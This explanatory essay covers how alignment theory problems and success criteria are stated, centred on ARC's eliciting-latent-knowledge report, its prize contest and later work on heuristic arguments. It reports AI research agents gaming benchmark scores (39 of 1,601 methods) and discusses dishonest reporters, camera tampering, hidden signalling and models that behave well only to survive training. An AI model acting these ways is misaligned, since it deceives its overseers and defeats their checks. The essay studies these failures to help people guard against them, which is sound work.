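# Writing problem statements and success criteria for AI systems that do alignment theory

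## What it means to state an alignment problem for an AI researcher

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Alignment theory is the part of that research that relies on argument and mathematics, often about systems more capable than any that exist. People have done most of this theoretical work so far, but AI systems already write code, run experiments and prove theorems, and their developers may soon hand them much of alignment research. Must people first write down what alignment theory should solve and how to recognise a solution, or can they leave that to the AI systems too?

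Stating an alignment problem for an AI researcher means writing a problem statement and a success criterion. The problem statement describes what the researcher should solve, precisely enough that someone outside the group that wrote it can work on it. The success criterion is the test that a proposed solution must pass.

There may be little time to decide. In November 2026 the newsletter *AI #193* quoted Anthropic's amended S-1, the document a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public. In it Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Companies list risks in such filings, so the warning is weaker than a forecast.

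### Training and its limits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is an alignment theory non-profit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021. It works on what it calls intent alignment, which means training models to be helpful and honest. A powerful model might otherwise try to manipulate and deceive people.

A neural network is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it instead of writing its behaviour line by line. They give the network an example, compute a number called the loss, which measures how far the output is from the desired one, and change every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many repetitions, the network does well on the training examples. Developers can't learn from this procedure how the finished network produces its outputs, and networks that work in very different ways can reach the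 same loss.

A model that behaves well in training therefore may not behave well in new situations. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several ways a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely. The input distribution, meaning the mix of situations the model meets, may shift. An adversary may supply the worst possible prompt, the reward signal may be wrong, or human oversight may fail. For example, developers might train an assistant on questions whose answers they can check, and people might then rely on it for questions that nobody can check. The input distribution has then shifted, and the assistant's good record doesn't show whether it tells the truth or tells people what they will accept as true.

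Experimenters study alignment by training systems and measuring what they do, but these measurements cover only the sampled inputs. If a model fails catastrophically on one input in a million, a test of a thousand random inputs has about one chance in a thousand of catching the failure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) therefore looks for ways to estimate a model's behaviour from its weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, gives the working rule of never assuming that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Under this rule, a low loss on 100 random inputs is not enough to conclude that the average loss is low.

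Theory and experiment are not cleanly divided. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes empirical research, which designs and runs experiments for a given notion of the aim, from conceptual research, which improves the understanding of the aim and how to measure it, and from direct alignment work, which engineers particular systems. He classes the design of benchmarks and metrics as conceptual research, although in practice experimenters do it and often find it the hardest part of their job. On this view, writing a success criterion is theoretical work even when the result is a short program.

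### Why theorists choose the worst case

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on worst-case alignment theory, which seeks alignment methods for which nobody can describe a plausible case of failure. An early ARC job advertisement, *ARC is hiring!*, described the goal as strategies that keep working however far developers scale up machine learning and however the resulting models work internally.

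The standard comes from computer science, where theorists commonly judge an algorithm by its performance on its worst-case input. A single plausible failure is enough to reject a method, even if the failure is unlikely. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) test their proposals against an imagined AI system that reasons much more tidily than they expect any real network to. They consider the test fair because such a system is logically and physically possible, and a method that fails on it might also fail on other systems.

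Some researchers study the worst case rather than the likely one, mainly because they fear running out of time. A method that relies on AI systems being unable to outsmart people may work for systems of roughly human ability but fail soon after systems pass that level, perhaps with little warning and before anyone has a replacement. They also think the worst case may be easier to work on, because a theorist can check an idea against a simple invented example without waiting for experiments on messy systems.

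The choice has drawbacks, some of which Christiano and his co-authors acknowledge. The failures in question may never arise, and a method that survives every plausible case may not exist. The word "plausible" is also imprecise. Nobody can specify a story about a future AI system as completely as a computer scientist can specify a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly, so someone has to judge whether the story is coherent and whether it matters.

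### From an informal goal to a machine-checkable criterion

Alignment aims differ in how far people have worked them out, and it helps to separate three stages.

An informal goal is a wish stated in ordinary language. One example is the Alignment Research Center's hope for "mechanistic anomaly detection", a tool that detects when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. A personal account from the center says this hope makes sense in English but nobody has turned it into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. An AI system given this goal would have to decide what the problem was before it could start working on it.

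A stated problem specifies the set-up, what counts as an attempt, and what shows that an attempt has failed. Outsiders can work on it, but people still have to judge the results. If the criterion is machine-checkable, a program such as a proof checker or scoring script checks the results instead.

The informal goal that an AI system should report honestly does not specify which questions the system must answer, what it means for a network to know something, or who decides whether a report was honest.

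Christiano and colleagues stated the problem of eliciting latent knowledge using the example of a network that predicts what a security camera will show after a given sequence of actions. Some actions tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict the video correctly, the network must in some form represent the tampering, which the video does not reveal. The task is to find a training strategy for a "reporter", an added component that answers questions using what the network has worked out. A critic defeats a strategy by describing a plausible case in which the reporter gives a bad answer. The critic must argue that the model understands the question, that the reporter's answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows it is wrong. People decide whether the argument succeeds. To keep those decisions easy, Christiano and colleagues consider only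 plain facts, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and leave borderline cases aside.

A machine-checkable version of the wish appears in work from August 2026 by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which they carried out in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They had AI agents search for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, among them deception, which they define as stating something the model privately knows to be false when under pressure. For deception the agents worked on a small open model, Gemma-2-2B, and the score came from three parts of a public benchmark called MASK. For each part a program computes the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

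closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that starts at 0.40 and reaches 0.70 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The program takes the geometric mean over the three parts (the cube root of the three fractions multiplied together), so a method that closes half the gap on two parts and none of it on the third scores zero, while an ordinary average would give it 1/3. No person needs to look at a result before the next attempt. The agents had no access to a second benchmark, DeceptionBench, and the top method beat the untrained model there too.

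The scored problem is narrower than the original wish. A scoring program needs questions on which it can tell an honest answer from a dishonest one, whereas eliciting latent knowledge concerns questions on which people cannot tell the difference. Chen and colleagues draw this contrast and class eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the work, calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even though benchmarks can quantify common failures.

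### Checkable is not the same as faithful

A problem statement is faithful if solving it as written gives its authors what they wanted. A criterion can be checkable and still fail this test, as the camera example shows.

Suppose people label the correct answers for scenarios that they fully understand, and the criterion is the reporter's loss on those labels, which any computer can calculate. A "direct translator" is a reporter that puts what the network has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" is a reporter that gives the answer a person would reach by watching the video. The person is right in every labelled scenario, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. When the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe. The problem is about this difference,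 and the criterion cannot detect it.

Errors in the labels make the problem worse because the human simulator reproduces a labeller's mistakes and the direct translator does not, so the dishonest reporter gets the better score. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an explanation for general readers, explains that removing every mistake from the training answers stops training from favouring what people believe, but does not make it favour the truth.

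Experiments reveal more ordinary gaps. Chen and colleagues found that improvements from optimising a single benchmark did not carry over to other tests, so they scored several together. They also checked whether a method damaged a model's general abilities, and disqualified it only if the confidence interval of the new score lay entirely below that of the old one. The winning method for deception passed this check even though the model's score for following instructions dropped by roughly ten points. With 200 test prompts, the interval was too wide for that drop to disqualify the method. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

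An AI system that optimises a criterion may also find and use such gaps. Specification gaming means raising the score on a criterion without doing what its writers meant it to measure. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods that their agents produced, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same training to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, though the researchers caution that their agents were not trying hard to escape detection.

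Human judges avoid some of this because they can reject a solution that meets the letter of a problem but misses its purpose. But judges are slow, and 1,601 methods were already too many for people to inspect by rerunning them. Judges also make mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how a programme of automated research could produce compelling results with critical errors that neither the people nor the AI systems notice, leaving developers confident in a system they had failed to align. According to the paper, this can happen even if no AI system sabotages the work.

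### Two answers and the evidence between them

One view is that people should write the problem statements and success criteria now. Christiano and colleagues took this view in passing in 2021, arguing that if finding better alignment methods will be an important task for AI systems, doing more of that work in advance shows whether the task is feasible and makes it easier to delegate. Cotton-Barratt makes a similar recommendation because he expects automated experiments to become plentiful before automated conceptual work becomes good, which would make it more valuable to specify which numbers the experiments should target.

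The other answer is to wait for AI systems that can write the problem statements as well as solve the problems. Cotton-Barratt's essay also offers some support for waiting. It suggests that anyone who could automate conceptual alignment research well would be approximately done, because those systems could prepare the rest.

Which answer is better depends partly on what AI systems do with and without a criterion. Chen and colleagues ran 30 searches that started from an experienced researcher's idea and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the results were about equally good. In that setting, the human contribution that mattered was the choice of benchmarks. They note that their agents have nothing to optimise where no benchmark exists.

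It also matters whether AI systems can pose problems worth solving. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian press report, describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 agents produced 936 studies in 12 weeks. People set the general directions, and the agents formed their own hypotheses. The agents often picked familiar topics or small variations on existing tests, and people had to sort out which results deserved attention. In a blind comparison of 202 of the agents' papers with human preprints, the agents scored higher for experimental rigour (9.02 against 7.00 out of 10) and lower for novelty (7.05 against 7.45). The novelty gap is small and both judges were AI systems, so the need for human sorting is probably better evidence of how well the agents chose problems.

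Earlier problem statements are also evidence about whether people can do this work ahead of time. They can if outsiders were able to use those statements and the solutions turned out to be what their authors wanted. But if their authors kept having to replace them as they learned more, a statement written today may be out of date when a capable AI system takes it up. The length of time between AI systems that can run experiments unaided and AI systems that can be trusted with conceptual work matters too. If it is long, a great deal of automated research would go into whatever criteria people had already written.

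## 2021 to 2022: eliciting latent knowledge becomes a stated problem

In December 2021 Christiano and colleagues published a description of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of how to train an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced the work in *ARC's first technical report* and described the main contribution as a collection of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem is hard. ARC did not claim to have discovered the problem. It hoped that readers would learn to judge progress well enough to start doing the research themselves, and within weeks it was paying readers to attempt it.

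### Earlier forms of the problem

An AI system and a person may describe the same world using different sets of basic concepts, or ontologies. A person's goal might mention a diamond, while the system's model of the world contains only the positions of atoms. Ontology identification means finding which arrangements of atoms count as the diamond, so that the goal still makes sense. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment organisation, began working on this problem long before ARC existed. The earliest write-up that Christiano and colleagues knew of, *Ontological crises in artificial agents' value systems*, proposed a solution.

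Over the next decade, other researchers described closely related problems. Some looked for reward functions that depend on the state of the world rather than on sensor readings. Eliezer Yudkowsky described a system that is trained on human judgements and learns to predict those judgements instead of the facts. Much of this earlier work also dealt with strange borderline cases, such as what an agent should value after it abandons the concepts used to define its goal. ARC set those cases aside and focused on neural networks trained by gradient descent.

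Christiano took about eighteen months to arrive at this problem statement. He had a doctorate in learning theory and had run the language model alignment team at OpenAI (AXRP, 2021). In June 2020, *Inaccessible Information* (Christiano, 2020) described a model that predicts what a woman called Alice will say next. The model may represent Alice's thoughts in detail, because they help to predict her speech. Its developers can check its predictions against what she says, but they have nothing against which to check its answers about her thoughts.

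A later post by Christiano, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, reduced the difficulty to a choice between the two behaviours in its title and proposed a three-step training method. He marked it as work in progress. In *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a collaborator examined the proposal, found many problems and could fix only some of them.

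The next version used mathematics. *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches* gives the human and the AI system separate models of the world and defines an ideal human answer:

HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

Here q is a question, s is a possible history of the world, O(s) is what an observer would see in that history, and ω is what the observer did see. The person considers every history that fits the observations, weights each by its probability, and answers from the result. This answer depends on the real world only through ω, so if two histories look the same on camera, the person gives the same answer in both, however well they reason.

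One of Christiano's collaborators then spent a week trying to solve a case of this version in a toy world. The resulting post, *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, includes a note that the ELK report has made it obsolete. Each of these versions was public and fairly precise, and its authors replaced it within months.

### The vault and the two reporters

The final 2021 version starts with a story about the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that guards a diamond. Its owners do not know how to operate the machinery, so they use an AI system that searches through sequences of actions. For each sequence, a network called the predictor predicts what the camera will show. People rate such videos, a model learns to predict their ratings, and the system carries out a sequence with a high predicted rating. A sequence that protects the diamond looks good on camera,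 but so does one that swaps it for a convincing fake. The search can return either, so the system can choose the swap without any motive to deceive.

The owners could install more cameras and have them watch one another. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would work against sufficiently sophisticated plans. They also thought it dangerous for the owners to rely on adding more sensors to protect themselves from their own security system. They preferred to question the system directly, through a reporter that shares the predictor's calculations.

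To analyse training methods, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* assumes that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of variables in which the probability of each variable depends on certain others. It assumes that the person reasons with a Bayes net too, but a different one. The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space that records what is at that point. The person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country".

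The direct translator, the honest reporter from the previous section, goes through the points in space, finds the diamond, and checks which of the person's categories that point belongs to. The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, then reasons as in the formula for HumanAnswer. Both reporters score equally well on ordinary training data.

### Four attempts to break the tie

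Christiano and colleagues looked for a better training method by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail. The builder then says what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. The builder may then argue that the breaker's world is implausible or inconsistent. If the argument succeeds, the breaker has to find another world; otherwise, the builder needs another strategy.

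The builder first proposes collecting better data by having one person operate the vault and try to fool other people, then taking the labels from the operator. Suppose a person could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. The operator exploits number 9, while the observers think only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and see nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates the observers now gets the answer wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

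The breaker replies with a reporter that still uses only human concepts but reasons more thoroughly than any observer. This reporter checks all hundred weaknesses and matches the operator's labels. It fails later, when the AI system uses a physical effect in transistors that no person knows about.

The builder can respond by giving people AI assistants that extend human science until people know about the effect. The breaker answers that gradient descent may find useful knowledge with far less computation than any process people can follow. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, the protein-folding network, with a system that could also explain why a given protein folds as it does. The second system might need much more computation to train. If a solution is allowed only slightly more computation than the original system uses, the assistants can reach that limit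 before people understand everything the predictor has learned.

The builder adds a term to the training loss that grows with the reporter's complexity. This should favor the direct translator, which only needs to map the predictor's concepts to human ones, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people think.

The breaker makes the predictor bigger. The human model stays the same size, but the dictionary grows as the two sets of concepts get further apart. The report gives an example in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks single cells. The people in this world see only how many cells are alive in each 1,000-by-1,000 block and think in terms of moving objects. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern.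 The simulator stores rules for how objects behave, which grow more slowly. Once the objects are large enough, the simulator, which is the dishonest reporter, is simpler than the translator.

The builder penalises reporters that take a long time to compute, because the simulator must work through the human model to answer even one question, while the translator can look up a result that the predictor has already computed.

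The predictor's size also helps the breaker. If its net has 10¹³ variables and an answer depends on many of them, looking up the answer is slow, while the simulator is fast as long as the training questions require only easy reasoning in the human model. The builder could try including questions that are very hard to work out from the video, but many of these, such as ones that depend on an encrypted message, would also defeat the translator. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever set of questions that is hard only for the simulator, and left this for further research.

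The remaining idea is to check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across many situations. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, and a pattern of actions, X, looks harmless but helps to disable the camera. When X occurs, the predictor assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a successful defence, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. People do not know what X does and give each event a 1% chance. When the diamond looks safe, they consider the two explanations equally likely.

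The human simulator therefore reports tampering in about 25% of the cases with X, a successful defence in about 25%, and hardly ever both. Two unrelated events with those frequencies would coincide in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports them in 49% and 1% of cases, and they coincide about as often as they would by chance, so a penalty for unexplained negative correlations would favour the translator.

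The breaker describes a simulator that anticipates the check by finding and adjusting answers that would show a suspicious correlation. To do this, it needs the direction of people's mistakes, which it could learn by running the predictor many times. That would be slow, but a model only twice the size of the human one might reveal the same mistakes with a small fraction of the computation. Christiano and colleagues called their argument far from watertight and thought there might be a consistency check that no cheating reporter could pass with little computation. So the breaker clearly won the rounds on data and complexity, but won those on computation and consistency only by assuming a world that might be impossible.

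### The success criterion

An appendix to the report states what a solution must do. It begins with an "unaligned benchmark": a network design, a loss, and a training procedure that produces a capable system with no attention to honesty. Whoever proposes a solution supplies a modified design that can also answer a question in ordinary language, and a modified training procedure that uses a similar amount of computation. The proposal succeeds if the trained system meets three conditions:

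1. It runs in about the same time as the benchmark.
2. When nobody asks it a question, its loss is about as low as the benchmark's.
3. When somebody asks a question, it does not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer.

The limits on resources keep the problem from becoming too easy. Without them, the builder could put as many resources into AI-assisted science as people needed to understand everything. The limits also reflect a prediction that developers will not adopt a safe method that requires far more resources than an unsafe one.

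A question counts only if it already means something to the person asking and its right answer would be obvious to someone who understood the situation. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a man called Bob whose brain contains tiny machines. When Bob is asked for a random number, the machines cause him to say 7. A reporter may attribute this to chance, because people have no better explanation of such choices anyway. When Bob is asked for the capital of France, he says Paris, but a machine has replaced the part of his brain that remembers facts. The reporter fails if it explains that Bob learned the answer at school.

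They called this restricted problem "narrow" elicitation and argued that solving it might be enough, because people could settle the harder questions later if AI systems kept them safe and gave them time to become wiser. Whether the problem statement is faithful depends on this argument, which they presented as a rough hope. They had no proof that a solution to the narrow problem would make a powerful system safe to use.

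The third condition depends on what it means for a network to know something, and the report gives signs of this instead of a definition. In a convincing counterexample, the question is about a definite fact, the two answers differ widely, and the fact has observable effects that people roughly understand. The system can use the relevant words as people do, and its predictions are good because something in its calculations tracks the fact. It also predicts better in this case than it would in a world where its stated answer were true. The builder may still dispute a counterexample that shows all these signs. Christiano and colleagues did not expect a formal definition before someone had solved the problem, and until then they left the final decision to human judgement.

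In practice, ARC's researchers applied the criterion themselves. A program could check the first two conditions for any trained system, since running time and loss are measurable. It could not check the third without a definition of knowledge, and it would have no right answers to compare with on the questions that matter. ARC's worst-case standard also depends on how hard and how inventively its researchers search for counterexamples, which no program can measure.

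One could object that a criterion this dependent on opinion is hardly a criterion. Christiano and colleagues answered that the proposals so far failed so plainly that the definition did not matter. They compared their informal arguments to a mathematician's informal proof, which anyone can ask to see in more detail. This is a reasonable defence of using the criterion to reject proposals, but it helps much less with accepting one. As proposals improve, their failures will be less obvious, and people will have to argue about what the system really knew.

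### A contest for outsiders

At the start of 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for training strategies for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals* did not require a solution. ARC promised $5,000 for a proposal that survived every counterexample it had described so far, so that breaking the proposal would require a new one. It promised $50,000 for an idea that it had not considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

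To make the bar usable, ARC listed nine features of a difficult world. For example, the predictor's neural network may be arbitrarily large and yet have a short description, and tampering may leave no trace that any later action could reveal. An entrant had to show that a strategy worked in a world with all nine features, or argue that the features could not all occur together. The bar could also rise during the contest, because when several people sent in the same idea, ARC could publish it with a counterexample that later entrants also had to address. ARC admitted that the rules were not fully precise and offered to comment on rough outlines by email.

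ARC judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that it paid $70,000 to eight of them, including $20,000 to Sam Marks for a single proposal. Holden Karnofsky would have received $15,000 but sat on ARC's board. By the end of the contest there were 197 proposals. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. About one proposal in six won a full prize, and nobody received $50,000.

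An earlier prize for alignment research drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds, according to *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*. The ELK contest attracted about twice as many as all four rounds together. Its precise problem statement may have helped attract entries, but so may its prize money, since each round of the earlier prize paid out only $10,000 to $20,000.

Some entrants already had a connection to the ELK report, which thanks Karnofsky and Carl Shulman, whose names appear among the proposals, for their comments. Other entrants were new to the field. In the comments under *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one winner who had joined the forum about a month earlier tried to rebut one of ARC's counterexamples. A newcomer who had learned the problem from the published text could therefore dispute a particular step with ARC.

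### What people proposed

Most entrants wanted to reward the reporter for some property that honest answers have and simulated human beliefs lack. In the most common version, the reporter would help a second AI system with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. ARC lists fifteen people and one team of three under this idea. Honest answers contain a lot of information about what the predictor has inferred, so they should be useful to the second system. ARC's counterexample was a reporter that gives false answers but passes information to the second system through its choice of words. Some entrants blocked this by allowing only short, fixed answers and requiring them to be consistent. ARC then had to assume a reporter that encodes its message in facts nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. It counted this as a further pessimistic assumption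 and awarded prizes to the proposals that forced it to make one.

Marks proposed requiring continuity. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera, and the screen shows a film of the diamond. Over successive attempts, he raises it in one second, half a second, a quarter of a second, and so on. Eventually the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so nobody can see it happen. The human simulator's answer then jumps from "stolen" to "safe", although the world has barely changed. Training could penalise such jumps, but measuring how much the world has changed is difficult because training has access only to the predictor's internal state. If the predictor stores information as sentences, inserting the word "not" changes its state only slightly but represents a large change in the world, so the honest reporter is the one whose answers jump.

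Another group of entrants limited how much of the predictor the reporter could read, hoping it could read enough to find the truth but not enough to work out what a person would believe. ARC replied with a variant of a counterexample from the original report, in which a robber disables the camera before he decides whether to steal the diamond. Once the camera is disabled, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may still steal it. A reporter under pressure to read little can stop at that point and answer "safe" without reading whether he steals it.

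A few proposals were to train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. Honesty might be the simplest policy for a weak predictor, and each later reporter would need only a small adjustment to stay honest. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers are optimistic about honesty for a similar reason. In ARC's counterexample, the predictor at some stage develops a second, quite different way of predicting the world. To stay honest, the reporter would then have to learn an entirely new translation, and simulating human beliefs may be easier.

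### What the organisers learned

The number and quality of the entries surprised the Alignment Research Center, and several contained tricks or counterexamples new to its researchers. But most explored approaches the researchers had already considered, and different people's proposals converged more than they had expected. A handful of families of proposals covered about 90% of the submissions.

The convergence is good evidence that people who read the statement understood the same problem, but weaker evidence that they had exhausted the plausible solutions. Entrants had read the same report and the same advice, so they could be expected to arrive at similar ideas. In the contest rules, ARC had steered them by saying that better data alone would probably not be enough, and that it was most interested in training methods that examine a model's structure as well as its behaviour.

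Judging was harder than the rules suggest. ARC reported that many decisions were fuzzy, that its standards differed somewhat between the two halves of the contest, and that it had "no doubt" made plenty of mistakes it had no time to correct. According to *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post from January 2022, ARC then consisted of two people, Christiano and Mark Xu, and ran the contest mostly to find researchers to hire. Human judging is practical for 197 proposals in a hiring contest. If AI systems wrote thousands of proposals, AI systems might have to judge them too, and people would then have to decide whether to trust those judges.

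The contest did not produce a solution, and the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had not required one. In the report, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. Later in 2022, ARC described a different open problem, formalising heuristic arguments, as central to its approach to ELK.

Later reviewers valued the report largely for its method. One former contestant got the most from watching the builder and breaker at work. Another reviewer praised how carefully it connected toy examples to philosophical problems, but still considered ELK unsolved. A third thought it was a model of how to present a concrete problem, but gave up after a few pages because it was so hard to read.

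### Experimental versions

Experimenters pursued the same aim with existing models, trying to find out what a model knows without relying on what it says. The research group EleutherAI runs a project on this problem. Its page, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, observes that language models learn to continue human text, and that people often write false things, so the most likely continuation is not always true. The project builds on Contrast-Consistent Search, a method by Collin Burns and colleagues that looks in a model's internal activity for a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, as truth does.

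Work of this kind tests one network at a time and no longer requires a method to work for every predictor. This lets researchers measure how often the extracted answers are right, if they choose questions whose answers they know. A method can pass such a test without resolving the central difficulty of ELK. A person's beliefs, like the truth, take opposite values for a statement and its negation, so a consistent feature might represent human opinion instead of fact. Christiano and colleagues had warned that a search for the neuron representing the diamond might instead find the neuron for "a person thinks there is a diamond". They expected the search to be manageable when a single neuron holds the answer, but worried about cases in which a familiar concept corresponds to a very complicated function of the network's internal state.

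Chen, Wen and Kirchner's scored experiments on deception in 2026 moved further from the original problem statement. They left out the questions that people cannot answer, and they also replaced the breaker's imagined worlds with a second benchmark.

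## 2022 to 2024: the search for a definition of heuristic arguments

During 2022 ARC turned from eliciting honest answers to the more mathematical question of what counts as an explanation of a model's behaviour. In the ELK report, ARC's favourite candidate solution was to examine why a model's outputs are consistent. By November, according to *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, ARC was working almost entirely on that idea. Over the next two years its researchers tried several criteria for a good explanation or a good estimate, and found problems with each.

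### From honest answers to explanations

Suppose the vault's owners have many recorded cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it really is in the vault. In these cases the predictor produces a specific pattern in which millions of pixels form a diamond, the views from several cameras match, and the diamond stays in place from one frame to the next. If the owners could explain how the network's weights produce this pattern, they could check whether the same explanation applies to a new case in which the diamond appears.

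The explanation might be that the cameras receive light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture stays the same, but the explanation fails because the arrangement was not stable. It fails even if the fake matches the diamond atom for atom. The atoms normally stay put because small disturbances cannot dislodge them, and the swap was a large disturbance.

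ARC named this approach mechanistic anomaly detection. In its general form, a function f combines the model with some property of its output, such as whether the diamond appears safe. Let E[f] be the average of f on a training set D. Given a new input x*, the task is to find how much of f(x*) − E[f] comes from the same reasons that make f vary on D. Unlike an ordinary anomaly detector, which looks for strange inputs, this one looks for inputs that the model handles in a strange way, even if they look normal. Christiano, who wrote the post, hoped it would also expose a model that behaves well only to survive training and then misbehaves in use.

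He sketched a detector for the simplest case, in which the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons with probabilities p₁ to p_N. The owners don't know which reasons are bad, but they have prepared the training set carefully enough that the bad ones together account for at most a tiny share ε of the effect. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the effect might therefore be the complete set of good ones. On a new input, the detector searches for such a set that doesn't explain why the diamond appears safe, and raises the alarm if it finds one.

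Christiano saw two weaknesses in this. If ε is one in a billion and there are a billion equally common good reasons, the detector can leave out any one of them and flag a harmless case. He thought this error was manageable, but he worried more about training sets that contain no robberies, because a clever defence against a robber would then be as unfamiliar as tampering. He suggested two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, both readings trace back to that one fact, while a robber has to falsify each reading separately. ARC set this idea aside because whether it worked depended on what an explanation was.

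ARC spent much of 2022 working on a definition of "explanation". By November, this work took up about a third of its research, and work on using explanations to detect anomalies took up another third.

### The presumption of independence

ARC's candidate for an explanation was the heuristic argument, a kind of reasoning that mathematicians already use when they cannot find a proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, identified its main ingredient as a default guess about two quantities X and Y:

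E[XY] = E[X] · E[Y]

This means that the average of a product equals the product of the averages, which is true when X and Y are independent. The presumption of independence is to estimate the average of the product this way until there is an argument that X and Y are related. The mathematician Terence Tao proposed essentially the same rule in 2012, and the aim in 2022 was to formalize it.

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime. Nobody knows how to calculate the probability that x and x + 2 are both prime, so the first guess presumes independence, which gives 1/(ln N)². People can then improve the guess by accounting for connections between the two numbers. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. All the known corrections together raise the estimate by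 about 30%. The first guess is the same for x and x + 1, but one of them is always even, so the corrected estimate is almost zero.

A longer example is Fermat's last theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For n = 4 and a fixed a, with b no larger than a, the sum lies between a⁴ and 2a⁴. That range contains a⁴ whole numbers, of which a have the form a⁴ + b⁴ and roughly 0.19a are fourth powers. If the two properties are independent, the expected number of values with both is about 0.19/a². Combining the chances for every a gives a probability of 2.8% that any solution exists.

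Christiano and colleagues then revised this figure several times:

- For a = 6, the only fourth power in the range is 7⁴ = 2,401, and 2,401 − 1,296 = 1,105 is not a fourth power. Ruling out this case lowers the estimate to 2.3%.
- Multiplying a solution by any whole number gives another solution, so only solutions without a common factor need separate chances. This lowers the estimate to 1.4%.
- Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range, which raises it to 1.7%.
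- Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which makes a match more likely and raises it to 2.2%.

For n = 3 the first estimate was badly wrong. The rule predicts that a solution almost certainly exists, and that there should be about three with numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The estimate fails because a formula turns one solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution arises from a smaller one in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are therefore none at all, and the estimated probability of a solution falls from nearly 1 to 0.

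Such an estimate can therefore be close to certainty and still be wrong, because its probability accounts for chance but not for arguments that nobody has noticed. But the presumption of independence can be more accurate than expert opinion. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions. The presumption of independence predicts infinitely many, very thinly spread, and a mathematician found one in 1988.

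### Six properties and a test

Christiano and colleagues wanted an algorithm that could weigh such arguments. They called it a heuristic estimator and modelled it on a proof verifier, a program that reads a statement and a supposed proof and checks whether the proof is valid. A heuristic estimator reads a mathematical quantity X and a set of arguments and always returns a best guess, which can be written G(X | π₁, …, πₙ). It does not have to find the arguments itself. They asked for six properties:

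1. The estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. Estimates are linear, so that G(aX + bY) = aG(X) + bG(Y) for the same set of arguments.
3. The estimator respects proofs. Someone who has a proof that X ≥ 0 can turn it into an argument after which the estimate of X is never negative, whatever other arguments are present.
4. An irrelevant argument does not change the estimate.
5. Repeating or reordering arguments does not change it.
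6. If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, then G(XY) = G(X)G(Y).

Two of the six properties were only informal, because nobody could define an irrelevant argument or a reason to think that two quantities are related. Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that had all six, and they warned that the properties might not be enough to make an estimator reasonable.

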